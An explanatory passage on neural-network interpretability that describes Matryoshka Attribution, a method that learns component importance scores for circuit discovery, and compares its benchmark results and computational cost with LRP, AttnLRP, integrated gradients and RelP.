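Some methods use far more computation than LRP and get better results, at least for parts of the model. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a score for every component. At each step, the program picks a random number k and turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k. It then runs the model, blending each component's activation with its activation from an altered prompt according to the component's weight. A backward pass shows how to change the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because k varies, training produces a ranking of components by importance that works for both small and large circuits.

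On a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task, the learned scores produced better circuits than AttnLRP, integrated gradients, direct replacement of each component and every other method the researchers tested. The differences were statistically significant.

The researchers used 5,000 training steps for their most detailed circuits. Each step takes at least two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as one RelP estimate for one pair of prompts. Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs, so training takes at least 50 times as much computation. It produces one ranking for a whole task, which could justify the extra computation for someone who studies a single behaviour in depth. The ranking doesn't explain individual outputs, so it can't replace a relevance pass for that purpose.
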